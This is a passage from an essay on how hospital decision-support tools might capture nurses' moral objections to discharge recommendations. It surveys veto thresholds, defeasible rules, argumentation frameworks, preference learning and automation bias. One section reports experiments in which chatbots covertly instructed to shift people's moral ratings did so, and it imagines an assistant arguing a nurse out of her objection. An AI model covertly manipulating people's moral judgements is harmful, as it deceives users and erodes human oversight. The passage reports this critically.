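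Suppose the discharge tool uses a standard of 6 on every criterion, a λ of 0.7 and a veto threshold of 4. The widow's discharge meets the standard on medical safety, follow-up care and need for the bed. Their weights add up to 0.8, which is above λ, so the discharge passes the first test, and without a veto the tool would recommend it. But its rating for company is 5 points below the standard, which exceeds the veto threshold, so the tool classes the discharge as unacceptable.

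The man with the affectionate family also stays in the hospital. His discharge meets the standard on criteria with a combined weight of only 0.6, and his perfect 10 for company counts no more than a rating that just reaches the standard. The hospital can therefore take the nurse's concern seriously without endangering him.

If the nurse had held a milder reservation and rated company at 3, the shortfall would have been 3 points and the widow's discharge would have gone ahead. This seems reasonable, but the result can depend heavily on the exact cut-off. In an example from Figueira's team, one option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4 on four equally weighted criteria, and its rival scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first option has the better average, 8.125 against 8.1. With a veto threshold of 3, it can no longer outrank its rival because it is 3.1 points behind on the last criterion, whereas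 a gap of 2.9 points would not have triggered the veto.

A version called ELECTRE III makes the opposition gradual. For each criterion, it measures opposition by a number *d*, which rises from 0 to 1 as the shortfall grows from a lower threshold to the veto threshold. Opposition has no effect until *d* exceeds *c*, the combined weight of the favourable criteria. Above that, the method multiplies *c* by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*) and compares the result with λ. If the lower threshold is 2, a shortfall of 3.8 for the widow gives *d* = 0.9. The result is 0.8 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.4, which is below 0.7, so the discharge fails. The tool still has to recommend discharge or not, so gradual opposition only moves the cut-off, from 4 to about 3.65.

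According to Figueira and colleagues, the weights and veto thresholds have no "true value" that already exists in the decision-maker's mind. The analyst and the decision-maker construct them together. If hospital managers did this without the nurses, they could easily make the nurses' veto useless. For example, with a standard of 6, no rating can fall short by more than 6 points, so nurses could never use a veto with a threshold of 6.

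Vetoes can also conflict. Suppose the patient who needs the bed is lying in a corridor, and another nurse considers that equally intolerable. If the tool compares "discharge" directly with "keep until morning", a veto may count against each, so that neither outranks the other. ELECTRE methods can classify two options as incomparable, whereas a weighted average always produces a winner or a tie. Incomparability probably represents a moral conflict more accurately, though it leaves the staff to decide. ELECTRE methods also suit hospitals poorly if they want a single score for every patient. In 2010, Figueira's team knew of no convincing way to derive scores from these methods, but *Electre-Score* (2019) proposed one.

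A veto changes the outcome but records almost nothing of the objection. The tool stores a rating of 1 for company, but not the fact that the problem is this particular night. If the widow's sister comes to stay, the rating remains 1 until somebody changes it.

### Rules with exceptions

A defeasible rule holds unless a listed exception, or "defeater", applies. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) write such rules as "when A then B unless C" in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. Their example is a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses to take a medicine. The robot acts rather than advises, but a decision-support system could use the same kind of rule to choose a recommendation.

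The refusal sets respect for the user's autonomy against the prevention of harm. The researchers resolve the conflict according to how much the user's health depends on the medicine:

| Medicine | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as insulin | Give the medicine and call for support immediately | If it is not urgent, do so within two hours |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Do not give it, and count the refusal | After ten refusals, call for support and restart the count |

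They then translate the rules into a programming language designed for social, legal and ethical requirements, and the translation changes one of them. In the written version, the two-hour delay covers medicines of "moderate" or "low" urgency. In the code, it applies only if urgency is *below* medium. The robot would therefore give a user who refused a moderately urgent medicine one minute instead of two hours, although nobody had reconsidered how much that refusal should count. The mistake is easy to correct once noticed, but a nurse who wrote an objection in ordinary English would probably never see the code.

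For the discharge tool, a rule of this form might recommend discharge when the score is at least 70, *unless* the patient lost a spouse within the past week and would be alone tonight, in which case it would hold the discharge until 9:00 tomorrow. With this rule, the software can recommend discharging the widow if her sister comes to stay, and can hold the discharge of a second recently widowed patient who scores 81 and would be alone.

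The nurse, however, objected on behalf of only one patient. A rule that names that patient would be faithful to the objection but wouldn't help the next widow. A rule about bereaved patients in general needs boundaries that the nurse never drew, such as covering a patient whose husband died six days ago but not one whose husband died eight days ago or one who lost a son. It also needs exceptions, such as when the patient badly wants to sleep at home, and perhaps a further exception if she says so only because she feels she is a burden. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no assurance that anyone has found all the defeaters, though it does let people add new ones.

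Defeasible rules suit moral exceptions much better than objections of principle. An "unless" clause keeps the rule but limits the cases it applies to. A nurse who thinks the ward shouldn't use the tool at all would need an exception that covers every patient, which amounts to deleting the rule.

Rules can also conflict, in which case the one with higher priority prevails. Townsend's team leaves the ranking to stakeholders such as clinicians, carers and patients. The team warns that even a seemingly obvious ranking, such as putting harm prevention before respect for autonomy, can fail when the harm is negligible and the interference with the person's freedom is serious.

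### Arguments and the values behind them

Formal argumentation represents a dispute as a network of arguments, some of which "attack" others, meaning that they count against them. In the original theory, by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, an argument survives only if every attack on it meets a successful counterattack. Trevor Bench-Capon, also a computer scientist, thought that this did not fully capture moral and legal disputes. In *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks*, he observes that an argument may attack another without defeating it, because people may care more about the value behind the attacked argument.

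In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon presents his framework as a model of disagreements in which nobody can show that either side is wrong. The framework has four parts: a set of arguments, a list of which ones attack which, a set of values, and an assignment of a value to each argument. An "audience" is a ranking of the values. One argument defeats another if it attacks it and the audience does not rank the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

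To find the result for an audience, the software deletes the failed attacks. It then looks for the largest set of arguments that contains no defeats and that defends each member against defeat from outside. The discharge example needs two arguments:

- *Bed*: discharge the widow tonight, because a patient in the emergency department needs her bed. Its value is access to care.
- *Company*: keep the widow until morning, because it would be cruel to leave her alone. Its value is compassion.

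Each attacks the other, so the ranking decides the result.

| Audience's ranking | Attack that fails | Surviving argument | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access above compassion | *Company* on *Bed* | *Bed* | Discharge tonight |
| Compassion above access | *Bed* on *Company* | *Company* | Keep until morning |

Adding arguments can make the result less obvious. Suppose the widow wants to sleep in her own bed. Her preference becomes a third argument, *Wish*, which attacks *Company* and whose value is autonomy. If the audience ranks autonomy first, compassion second and access last, *Company* still defeats *Bed*, but *Wish* defeats *Company*. *Bed* therefore survives, even though its value ranks lowest, and the tool recommends discharge. The software can show the nurse that the objection failed because of what the widow wants, not because the hospital ranks access above compassion.

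If we leave out the widow's wish and the hospital has programmed the tool to rank access above compassion, the nurse may accept both arguments, every attack and all the facts, but still object to the ranking. The framework cannot represent this objection as an argument, because the ranking is an input. If the tool let nurses add arguments but not question the ranking, they could add more arguments from compassion, such as that the widow wept when she heard she was going home, but *Bed* would defeat any that conflicted with it.

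The software could instead treat the nurse as a second audience and calculate results for both audiences. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) extends this idea by defining degrees of agreement between agents who rank values differently. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) distinguishes arguments that survive under at least one ranking from those that survive under every ranking. In the two-argument example, *Bed* and *Company* each survive under only one. The tool could therefore tell staff that its recommendation depends on how they rank access and compassion, which a score of 78 does not show. If the sister came to stay, and the software let established facts defeat any argument that contradicted them, *Company* would fail under both rankings. The nurse and the hospital could then agree on discharge without settling their dispute about values.

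In some fields, an outside authority can supply the ranking. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) models a customer's claim against a bank for a refund after an unauthorised payment. It ranks customer protection first because courts typically do, so the customer's arguments win even if the bank complied with the law. A hospital ward has no comparable body of rulings on weighing bereavement against the need for beds, so whoever configured the software would probably choose the ranking.

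Even the nurse might not be able to supply a suitable ranking. If compassion ranks above access, *Company* wins whether the emergency patient has a broken wrist or a heart attack. Most nurses would let the widow stay in the first case and find her a taxi in the second, but no single ranking of the two values produces both decisions. A designer could split access into "urgent access" and "routine access", but the list of values would then grow just as the list of exceptions did.

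### The moral council

Others besides the nurse and the hospital have a moral stake in the discharge. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a "moral council" inside a machine, with a software representative for each stakeholder. In the paper's example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal, and has to decide whether to alert the police. The parents' norms favour telling only the parents, the manufacturer's favour protecting its customers' privacy, and the law's favour calling the police.

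The arguments leave two defensible positions, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the researchers assume a ranking of six values, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Each position rests on several values, so the software also needs a way to compare sets of values. One standard method ranks calling the police higher, while another ranks the two positions equally. The choice of method, which parents would not hear about, could therefore decide whether the police are called.

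In a later design, Liao, Pardo and colleagues, in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer assume a general ranking of values or stakeholders, because people may not agree on one. Their system looks for agreement at four levels:

1. It evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately and checks whether the conclusions conflict.
2. It puts all the arguments together, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
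3. It pools the norms from which stakeholders argue, so that a new argument can combine premises from several of them.
4. It applies rules that say which stakeholder takes priority in the situation at hand.

The researchers test the levels on a smart speaker that has picked up information about a serious danger to society. The user's norms call for protecting privacy but also for reporting such dangers. The manufacturer's norms call for collecting data without permission in an emergency, and the law's norms call for legal compliance. After the second level, the speaker still has two incompatible courses of action. Pooling the norms adds to the conflict. The manufacturer accepts that it does business in Norway, and the law requires companies that do so to follow European data protection rules, which together produce a new argument and a third course of action. Only the fourth level resolves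 the conflict, using rules that rank the law above the manufacturer when the device collects data and above the user when it detects a threat. The speaker then complies with the law and reports the danger, overriding the user's claim to privacy.

On the ward, the third level could be the most valuable. Suppose the nurse's norms include "a patient widowed this week counts as vulnerable", and the hospital has a rule against sending vulnerable patients home alone at night. Neither norm alone would keep the widow in hospital, but the two together would. The nurse's objection would succeed under the hospital's own rule, so nobody would have to decide whether nurses outrank managers.

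The council has a serious limitation, though, in handling objections raised during a decision. Liao and colleagues assume that stakeholders cannot be available every time the system makes a decision, so their representatives work from norms that people supplied earlier for situations they foresaw. A representative of "the nurses" might have no norm that covers this widow, even while a nurse at the screen is objecting. The designers allow later amendments, so a discharge tool could let the nurse add a norm on the spot. But all the representatives must share one formal vocabulary, and the system takes the priority rules for the fourth level as given.

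*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) shows that newer designs have similar problems. Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In this framework, the participants' own preferences determine which attacks between arguments succeed, so participants could misreport their preferences to make their arguments win. The framework can also use only the values on the list it receives. If the hospital's list contained safety, efficiency and autonomy but not compassion, the nurse would have to recast the objection, most likely as a doubt about safety that the nurse doesn't have.

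### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

The widow's rule needed one exception after another, and some philosophers think no amount of extra work would have completed it. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that moral judgement is uncodifiable. If people tried to reduce their moral outlook to a set of rules, however subtle, cases would eventually turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen even if they hadn't changed their minds, because their outlook was never equivalent to a formula.

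Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but it may give me none if I learn that you stole it from the library. An empty house counts against sending the widow home, but it might count in favour of sending home a grieving man who has had visitors all week and longs to be alone. If Dancy is right, rules fail because "would be alone tonight" has no fixed moral weight that a programmer could enter.

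Townsend's team cites a related argument that bears directly on weighted averages. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that the moral status of an act is generally not the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Factors can matter in combination, so being alone and being newly widowed may each be bearable but together make a discharge cruel.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied the uncodifiability argument to machines in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that nobody could write moral rules that a person without moral understanding could apply correctly in every situation. Applying the rules always requires some judgement, which on their view a rule-following machine lacks. They add that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons. Their argument is about autonomous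 weapons, which would select whom to attack without a human making the decision.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularists such as Dancy that people learn words like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be hard to explain if the cases had no pattern in common. This is a strong reply to the claim that morality has no pattern, but a weaker one to McDowell, since people may be able to follow a pattern they can't write down. The reply also suggests that software might learn such a pattern from examples without anyone stating the rules, which is the approach behind models trained on people's moral judgements.

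The uncodifiability argument seems right, at least, that any manageable list of hand-written rules and exceptions will sometimes give the wrong answer. Such rules can still be useful. A hospital whose tool held back most newly bereaved patients who would otherwise go home to an empty house would treat people better than one whose tool ignored bereavement.

### Carrying a judgement without making one

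A defender of decision-support systems can accept everything McDowell says. The nurse has already judged that the discharge would be cruel, and the software only has to pass that judgement on to the people and programs that should act on it. It can do this without understanding the judgement, just as a letter can. Townsend's team similarly describes its robot as carrying out moral choices that people make.

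The reply works for the nurse's original request. Any computer can follow the instruction "Hold this patient's discharge until 9:00 tomorrow or until the senior nurse replies" without a theory of cruelty or a rule about widows.

But software that reasons with an objection has to apply it in circumstances that the nurse may not have considered. Three changes to the example test how far the nurse's judgement will stretch:

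- The widow's sister arrives, and the exception lapses because the widow is no longer alone. The two have not spoken for ten years, and the widow is dreading the night even more.
- The second bereaved patient, who scored 81, tells staff that her husband beat her and that she is looking forward to a quiet house. The tool holds her discharge anyway.
- At midnight, a patient with a heart attack needs the widow's bed. The nurse's hold is still in force, but the nurse made that decision when the emergency department was quiet.

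In each case, the software does exactly what the nurse's words imply, but probably not what the nurse would want. Adding facts about estranged sisters and violent husbands would correct these errors but leave others. Contrary to the reply, the software would have to make a new moral judgement to apply the objection properly.

The tool can avoid this by asking instead of inferring. When the sister arrives, it could ask the nurse on duty whether the objection still stands. For the second patient, it could display the earlier objection and ask whether the same concern applies. At midnight, it could alert the senior nurse that circumstances have changed since the hold began. The software would still need to recognise which changes are relevant, but a mistake would take up a minute of a staff member's time and would not send anyone home or keep anyone in. If it asks too often, busy staff will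 start to dismiss the questions.

Asking is harder to arrange when the software contains judgements from more than one person. The threshold of 70 reflects the managers' judgement, and the nurse objects to the result. To produce a single recommendation, the tool needs a rule for which judgement prevails, such as a weight, a veto threshold, a ranking of values or a ranking of stakeholders. Whoever wrote that rule decided, without knowing anything about the widow, how much the nurse's objection would count. The tool could instead show both judgements, name the people who made them, and leave the conflict to someone with the authority to settle it that night.

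## Models trained on people's moral judgements

Instead of writing rules, designers can show people many cases, record their decisions and train a model to predict them. Computer scientists call this preference learning. Such a model might pick up patterns that nobody can write down. But the people who supply the examples disagree, and most training methods resolve these disagreements long before a nurse sees a recommendation.

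### From choices to priority weights

Much of the research on this approach concerns kidney transplants. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used moral judgements from the public to break these ties.

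The researchers first asked 100 people online which attributes of patients an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. They kept the three most popular attributes and gave each two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight patient profiles, which make 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people then chose, for each pair, which patient should get the only available kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

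To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each profile *i* a score *p*ᵢ, so that the probability of a person choosing *i* over *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The software finds the scores that best fit the choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest to 1.

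| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Suppose the last place in a set of swaps could go to either of two patients with cancer in remission, a 30-year-old who drank heavily or a 70-year-old who rarely drank. The formula gives 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.024) = 0.6, so it predicts that 60% of people would choose the younger patient and 40% the older. But the software breaks the tie by picking the set with the higher total score, so the younger patient gets the place every time and the predicted disagreement has no effect on the result.

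The size of the majority hardly matters either. In simulations of five years of matching, the adapted software matched the top-scoring profile nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring one, while the standard software treated all profiles about equally. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed, so a profile that people narrowly preferred did about as well as one they overwhelmingly preferred.

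Objections of principle disappeared even earlier. In the first survey, 80 answers were in favour of the policy considering age and 10 were against, so age was included. The second survey had no option to refuse, so a participant who thought it wrong to ration kidneys by drinking habits still had to choose between two patients who differed only in those habits.

Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights on real patients. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons in setting the weights. They used the weights only to break ties, so no moral preference could reduce the number of transplants.

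### What the choices leave out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public to find out what such models miss. Participants discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs, explaining their reasoning as they went.

Many earlier models assume that people multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add up the results. Some participants did roughly that, but half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts first. One considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many, because losing a parent would be terrible whether it happened to one child or two. Others cared about dependents only if they were young. A fixed weight per dependent cannot represent either view, although a more flexible model could.

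More flexible models would not recover people's reasons, however. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient wouldn't look after the new kidney. Others thought that patients should answer for their past behaviour. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker, so a model that learns only from choices can't tell the groups apart. But if the heavy drinker had since completed treatment for addiction, the first group would have much more reason to reconsider than the second.

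Four of the 20 volunteers changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, sometimes because they wanted to know more about the patients. One made a choice and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Ordinary training data would record this choice the same way as a confident one. The interviews show that people who make the same choice can hold very different moral judgements, though 20 volunteers can't establish how common any of this is among doctors or nurses.

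### How language models choose

Instead of surveying people, a hospital might ask a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of human writing about morality. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on kidney dilemmas from earlier studies with human participants. In one experiment, each model was given 14 pairs of patients, 60 times per pair. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents.

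People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. For the eight models in this comparison, the figure ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%. The models usually agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect. In dilemmas that divide people, most models often preferred the patient whom the majority had rejected.

The researchers defend comparing one model with a crowd, even though a single person would also give fairly consistent answers. They argue that a hospital would probably consult the same model repeatedly, so the spread of that model's answers is what matters. This is a good reason for concern, but making the answers more random wouldn't solve the problem. A hospital would want a tool that consistently reported that 17% of people would disagree, rather than one that changed its answer in 17% of cases.

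The models also rarely expressed indecision. When given the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the dilemmas, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference.

Further training helped somewhat. The team took decisions from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, then trained four smaller models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other 10. With the coin flip available, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also began to give undecided answers, but more than 60% of these were for cases in which the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had not. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

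For the discharge tool, this distinction matters more than overall accuracy. A model that reports uncertainty at the right rate but for the wrong patients would direct staff to easy cases while recommending with high confidence that the widow be sent home.

### Seven in favour, three against

Suppose a hospital is training its discharge tool and asks ten staff members to judge the widow's case. Seven would send her home, and three think it would be wrong to leave her alone that night. The tool could learn from their answers in several ways.

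| Method | What the tool stores | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Discharge" | Discharge |
| Average | 0.7 | 70% support for discharge |
| A model of each person | Ten answers, with the person who gave each | Seven to three, and who the three are |

With a majority label, the widow's case looks the same as one on which all ten staff agreed. If the same three people objected to a hundred similar discharges, the tool would be trained on a hundred cases that appeared unanimous, and the objections of 30% of the staff would have no effect on what it learned.

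An average of yes-or-no answers preserves the relative size of the minority. If staff rated the discharge from 0 to 10, however, ten ratings of 7 would have the same average as seven 10s and three 0s, even though only the second group includes people who find the discharge intolerable. The hospital could preserve this difference by storing the full distribution of ratings, but it still wouldn't know who objected.

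*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) preserves disagreement between the people who labelled its data by modelling each of them. The dataset contains 107,620 online comments, labelled for toxicity by 17,280 people who disagreed with each other about 36% of the time. The system predicts how each person would label a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's earlier labels and characteristics such as gender and political affiliation. A designer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system then draws many juries that fit this description, predicts their votes and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often other juries would have decided differently.

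When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the classification changed for 14% of comments. The system also predicted individuals' labels better than a standard model did. Its average error was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for the standard model.

Suppose that four of the ten staff on the ward are nurses, including all three objectors. A jury with the same mix as the staff would favour discharge by seven to three, while a jury of nurses alone would oppose it by three to one. Whoever selects the jury therefore decides whether the tool recommends sending the widow home. Gordon and colleagues accept this and argue that designers should make the choice openly. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, that choosing whose views to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them is a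 moral decision. Collecting preferences moves the moral question into these choices, where it may be harder to see. A jury is more open to scrutiny than a majority label because a nurse could at least look up its composition and object to it.

Even so, the jury's majority overrides the three objectors unless the hospital also lets an objection block the decision. The jury can show that nurses tend to object, but not why, because it was trained on labels. Its objections are also only predictions. The model might predict an objection to a discharge that the real nurse would happily carry out, or fail to predict one based on something that only a person at the bedside would notice.

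Modelling individuals also takes a lot of data. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of several sessions. Models trained separately on each person made fewer errors than a language model trained on everyone's answers together. The comparison is not clean, because the individual and pooled models were of different types, but the result is consistent with the jury results. When Dickerson and colleagues gave language models only a few examples of one person's choices, the models failed to recover that person's preferences. A nurse who has a moral objection three times a year would provide far too few examples.

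### Retraining on overrides

A hospital could also regularly add its staff's latest decisions to the tool's training data. Their objections could then change the software directly. But unless the hospital adds the reasons too, the data will record an override only as a patient's details and that she stayed, and the tool can easily learn the wrong pattern from it.

A tool trained on staff decisions may learn nothing from their moral objections. Suppose it predicts what staff will decide, and its inputs include whether patients live alone but not whether they are bereaved. Over a year it assesses 200 patients who live alone and score between 75 and 80. Nurses keep four of them overnight because of a recent death and discharge the rest. The tool's best prediction for the whole group is "discharge", which is right 98% of the time. It treats the four moral exceptions as noise and recommends discharge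 for the next bereaved patient in the group too.

If the hospital adds bereavement as an input, the tool may make the opposite mistake and turn the nurses' exceptions for individual patients into a general rule. If the training data include five recently bereaved patients, four of whom the nurses kept, the tool might learn that bereaved patients should stay. It would then recommend keeping the woman whose violent husband has died and who is looking forward to a quiet house. It may also lose the time limit, because "kept until 9:00" and "not ready for discharge" can be recorded under the same label.

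The damage is different if the tool is meant to predict medical safety. Labelling the widow "not ready" would train it to predict that patients like her are less medically stable, which the nurse never claimed. Such a tool should learn from what happens to patients after discharge rather than from overrides.

Silent objections also affect retraining. Suppose a tool recommends discharge in ten similar cases, each handled by a different nurse. All ten nurses think discharge is wrong, but six accept it because the ward is full. The data will show six decisions for discharge and four against. Retraining on these decisions would make the tool more confident in recommending discharge, even though all ten nurses opposed it.

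Even people who answer freely are not entirely consistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, each of which repeated six of the pairs twice. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and they were less consistent on pairs with more conflicting considerations. One type of individual model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent group. Its predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse over time after training.

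Some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and others may have been tired. The tool should give more weight to a nurse's recent decisions if the nurse has reconsidered, but less if the nurse was exhausted at the end of a shift. Keswani and colleagues, who ran this repeated survey, conclude that researchers can't distinguish the two from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well. Their participants were lay people judging hypothetical patients over about two weeks, so the percentages may not apply to nurses' overrides, but the difficulty of telling a change of mind from a lapse does.

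The structured objection record would help here, because the hospital could use its entries to keep one-off exceptions out of the retraining data.

### Language models as readers of objections

If a language model drafts the objection record from the nurse's note, it has to recognise that the note contains a moral objection and restate the objection without changing its meaning.

Models seem to be good at recognising moral language. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compared them with human annotators on social media posts and found that the models missed less of the moral content. An independent expert reviewed some posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and usually agreed with the model. The researchers chose those posts because of the disagreement, so the result doesn't measure overall accuracy. Still, a model like this could probably find moral objections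 in override comments that a search for words expressing annoyance would miss.

Identifying the value behind an objection is harder. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) tested models on passages that appeal to moral values in support of a demand. The models had to mark the words that expressed the values, and the researchers scored them from 0 to 1 on how many they found and how many of their marks were right. No model scored above 0.20, or above 0.22 when partly correct marks counted. The models did much better at restating the demand. Two annotators rated the restatements in 73 examples 4.27 on average, which the researchers consider high.

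These results suggest that a model reading the nurse's note would probably correctly identify the request, which is to keep the widow until morning. It would be more likely to get the reason wrong. The nurse wrote "Widowed on Sunday, nobody at home" and never mentioned cruelty or compassion. A model might give the reason as "patient safety", which is common in hospitals but is not this nurse's reason.

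Careful instructions can reduce such distortions. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), researchers told models to identify the morally loaded words in news articles and keep them in their summaries. Readers thought these summaries preserved the moral framing better. Experts who reviewed the work stressed keeping direct quotations and warned that a model may add or alter moral framing. This is another reason to keep the nurse's own words in the record.

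Managers would face a further problem if they asked a model to summarise hundreds of objections. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising public opinion. For two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. The researchers then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

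Every model's scores were lower for people who thought they were in the minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The gap is small but unlikely to be chance, since randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002. Another trained model produced the scores, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's. The researchers also noticed that self-described minorities often wrote with less confidence, which may make their views easier to overlook.

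According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), researchers still need techniques for representing diverse views without merging them into a false consensus. In the meantime, a hospital could have its software count each kind of objection before any model summarises them, and link every sentence of the summary to the original notes. A ward with ten objections a year needs no summary, because the manager can read them all.

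### Arguing the nurse out of it

A language model that can read an objection can also answer it. When the nurse types the note about the widow, an assistant might reply that she is medically fit, that an emergency patient is waiting and that most bereaved people cope with the first night. All of this could be true, but the nurse might then delete the note and accept the discharge, and the hospital would never learn that anyone had objected.

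Recent experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots can shift people's moral views for weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. For some acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to push the rating towards the other end of the scale. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts they had considered seriously wrong fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the persuasive conversation, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

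High ratings tend to fall on a second measurement anyway, though the researchers report that this does not explain the result. A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing two opposing chatbots. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a model that argued either for following moral rules or for maximising overall well-being. The groups started out alike, but each moved towards its own model's principles, and they still differed two weeks later. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) indicates that a model may not need to give an argument to influence people's judgements.

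None of these participants were professionals treating a real patient, and a nurse who has just sat with the widow may be much harder to persuade. In the first two experiments, the researchers also told the models which side to argue. A hospital might never do that, but one that bought the tool to free beds would have a motive to make its assistant question every delay. An assistant that reasoned mainly from the number of patients waiting would resemble the model that argued from overall well-being.

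Sometimes the nurse should withdraw the objection. If the assistant points out that the widow has asked to sleep in her own bed, doing so may be the right response. The hospital therefore shouldn't aim to protect every objection from challenge, but it needs a record that shows later readers what changed the nurse's mind.

The software could therefore save the original note before the model responds, and keep it even if the nurse later revises or withdraws the objection. The model could restate the note and ask about missing details, such as whether the concern applies only to tonight. The senior nurse, who has to sign the reply, would make the arguments for sending the widow home.

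## What makes decision-makers object or comply

A hospital can give its nurses a well-designed objection form and still receive no objections. Before filling it in, a nurse has to notice that a recommendation is wrong and be willing to act on that. Automation bias can stop people from noticing the moral problem. Algorithm aversion, by contrast, leads people to reject a machine's output even when it is as good as a person's, so they may override it for non-moral reasons. Much of the recent evidence on both tendencies comes from the military, because armed forces now use decision-support systems to choose targets.

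### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. The user is often far from the person affected and sees a symbol or a score instead of that person's suffering. Users also tend to treat software as if it made its own decisions, so they feel less responsible for the result and have less reason to question it.

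Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals used to judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But a doctor who has to turn off life support may be relieved to think that the computer made the decision. If the system has usually been right, overworked staff may also start to follow it by default.

The discharge tool could have the same effect. A bed manager working through a list of scores in an office sees only the widow's score of 78, while the nurse has sat with her and knows that her husband died on Sunday.

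Cummings cites evidence that people are more likely to comply when they are distant from the victim. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an authority figure told volunteers to give another person, who was really an actor, increasingly strong electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% of the volunteers refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of contact. Cummings also cites evidence about responsibility. When researchers interviewed 29 computer science students, the students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. In a flight simulator experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors caused by automation bias.

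None of these studies measured whether an interface reduces moral objections, so the moral buffer is a plausible hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

### Approving strikes

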